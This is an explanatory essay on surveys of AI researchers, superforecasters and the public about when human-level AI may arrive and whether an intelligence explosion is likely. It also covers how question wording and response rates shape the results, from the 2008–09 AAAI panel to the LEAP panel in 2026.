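In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the leading machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell; Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars; and the philosopher Margaret Boden, a sceptic about long-range forecasts.

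An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI worked by email and phone for several months in three groups, covering the pace and control of AI, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Members were also sceptical about a "coming singularity" and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on pace and control suggested explaining to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more clearly, so that they could estimate how likely it was.

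The chairs gave no vote, probability or date, so the strength of this scepticism is hard to judge. It partly reflected slow progress in the field, which AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. Five years later, according to Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion*, many AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

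### Asking for a date

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely cited survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040.

They contacted 549 people, and 170 replied. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and were probably inclined to expect it early. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, and their median forecast was 2050.

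For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a more representative group. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21 per cent) responded. They also set a higher standard for the machines, which had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace's team widened the survey to six conferences and journals. This time 2,778 researchers responded (15 per cent), and 1,714 of them answered the question about when machines would meet that standard.

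| Asked in | Survey | What machines have to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Every or almost every task people do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | Same as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |

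Both the question and the respondents had changed by the time the forecast moved from 2040 to 2061, so the jump does not mean that researchers became more pessimistic. The rounds from 2016 onwards are easier to compare. The predicted date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Recruiting researchers from a wider range of conferences may account for part of that shift.

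### How wording moves the date

In the same surveys, Grace's team asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 these respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 122 years, or by about 2138, compared with 2061 for all tasks. In 2023 the dates were still 69 years apart, at 2116 for all occupations and 2047 for all tasks.

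The questions about tasks and occupations should have nearly the same answer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. The answers may have differed because people who were asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thought about their difficulties in more detail. The answers were also inconsistent in another way. In 2016 researchers expected it to be about 88 years before machines could do the work of an AI researcher, almost twice as long as they expected it to be before machines could do every task.

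The form of the question also affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent, while others gave the chance for a fixed number of years ahead. The second method generally produced later dates. Wording can move the date by much more than the 13-year difference between the forecasts in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a change between two rounds with identical questions is more informative than either date.

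The answers a survey offers can also hide what respondents think. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2008–09 panel, asked 193 AAAI Fellows when machines would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence against Bostrom's warnings. But someone who expected human-level machines in 2040 and superintelligence soon afterwards would also have answered "more than 25 years".

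### What researchers thought of a runaway

Grace's team also asked how likely the explosion argument was to be broadly correct. In their version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. This feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for runaway progress likely or quite likely to be right, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The answers in 2023 were much the same, with just over half giving the argument at least an even chance. Researchers now expected human-level machines 13 years earlier, but they were not noticeably more convinced by the argument.

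The researchers were judging an argument that begins with AI doing nearly all research, so 80,000 Hours slightly overstates their answers when it summarises them as about a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion once machines can do all tasks. They gave lower odds when asked about a short period after human-level AI. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and 50 per cent within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's earlier respondents also gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance within two years, but 75 per cent within thirty.

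The typical researcher in these surveys thought a sudden runaway was possible but unlikely, and a slower rise to far above human ability was at least as likely as not. This view is more favourable than the 2008–09 panel's, although the panel gave no probability to compare.

### Who answers

When only 15 or 20 per cent of the researchers invited to a survey respond, the result depends on why the others didn't. If half of AI researchers expect human-level machines within twenty years, and they are twice as likely as the rest to respond, they will make up two-thirds of the replies. A larger sample doesn't correct this, since the proportion would be the same with 200 replies or 2,000.

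In 2024 AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced AI researchers to join her on the association's second panel, which studied 17 topics. Seven of the panel's members, including Horvitz, Selman and Etzioni, had also served on the first panel in 2008–09. AAAI (2025) supplemented the panel's work with a survey of 475 people, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, and more than half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and the report warned readers about the resulting bias. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body.

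In the section on AGI, 76 per cent of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the question, which covered all current approaches. Someone could give the same answer while expecting new methods to produce AGI within five years. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and it isn't clear whether the respondents would have counted that as a current approach.

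The survey also found that 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These results are compatible because many people who reject a complete halt would accept a slower pace. Neither measures belief in an intelligence explosion, since a researcher may want slower development because of worries about cyberattacks or unemployment.

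Public statements are even more selective, because only people who agree sign them. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Their warning is good evidence that prominent researchers take the possibility seriously, but not of how many of their colleagues do.

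### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict the future, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public.

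The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

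LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the panel's median chance that it does not is one in five. Combining the two medians gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. LEAP's date is later than the 2047 of Grace's 2023 survey, even though LEAP's definition excludes physical work and should be easier to meet. The LEAP panel includes many people who are not AI researchers, and its members forecast when most of the panel will recognise AGI, while Grace's team asked when machines could be built.

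For an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually been asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of 2030. Someone could have answered 23 per cent while being certain that most of the panel would choose something slower. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a corrected description. A critic had also complained that even the slowest scenario required very capable AI, so people who expected little progress had no suitable answer.

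### Fast progress without a runaway

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute designed a round of questions about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports results on coding tests, data centres, hiring and company valuations, but gives no probability of an intelligence explosion. METR (2025) had asked about accelerating AI research more directly, but only in a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters, too few to represent any profession.

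LEAP's economic forecasts offer indirect evidence. In its "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Even in this scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5 per cent a year in 2050, up from about 2 per cent recently. At that rate an economy doubles every 14 years instead of every 35, which would be exceptionally fast for a rich country but far from a singularity. The median expert gave growth of at least 10 per cent a one-in-ten chance.

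These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which also covers lifespans. In the rapid scenario, experts expected US life expectancy to rise from 79 years in 2023 to 95 in 2100. That is a gain of about two and a half months per calendar year, roughly a fifth of the rate that longevity escape velocity requires.

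The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, which includes electricity, and 24 per cent to level 9, which includes agriculture. Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans, is the closest of the three to a singularity. Experts gave it 11 per cent and superforecasters 8.5 per cent.

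### Experts, forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and much larger disagreement within each group. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the institute also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public, asking separately how fast AI will improve and how it would affect the economy. None of these surveys treats biologists as a separate group. Scientists have answered surveys about using AI in their work, which is a separate question from whether AI will improve itself without limit.

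The public now tends to expect slower progress than experts do. In spring 2026 the median expert thought that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Walsh found the opposite in 2017, when non-experts gave human-level machines a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and AI experts gave them the same chance by 2061. But his non-experts were readers of an online article about AI, who were probably more enthusiastic than the average person.

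Experts and superforecasters have both underestimated AI's abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions it could score.

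In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey by Grace's team of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

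Todd, a writer on AI and member of the LEAP panel, notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Their record is a reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive earlier than the median dates, but it gives much less reason to expect society to change as fast.

### What changed people's minds

Nobody running these surveys has reported asking respondents what changed their minds. Grace's team invites a new group each time, so a different forecast date may mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. Zhang and colleagues questioned some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. These respondents' forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

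LEAP can follow the same people over time and collects written reasons for their forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, after nine months of rapid progress, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's importance on Silver's ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15 per cent moved up by more than a point and 11 per cent moved down by more than that.

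Some experts have shifted their forecasts much further. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, describes experts who now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, and links the change to AI's growing role in research. A journalist looking for people who have changed their minds will usually find some, but only a survey that questions the same people again can show how common such changes are.
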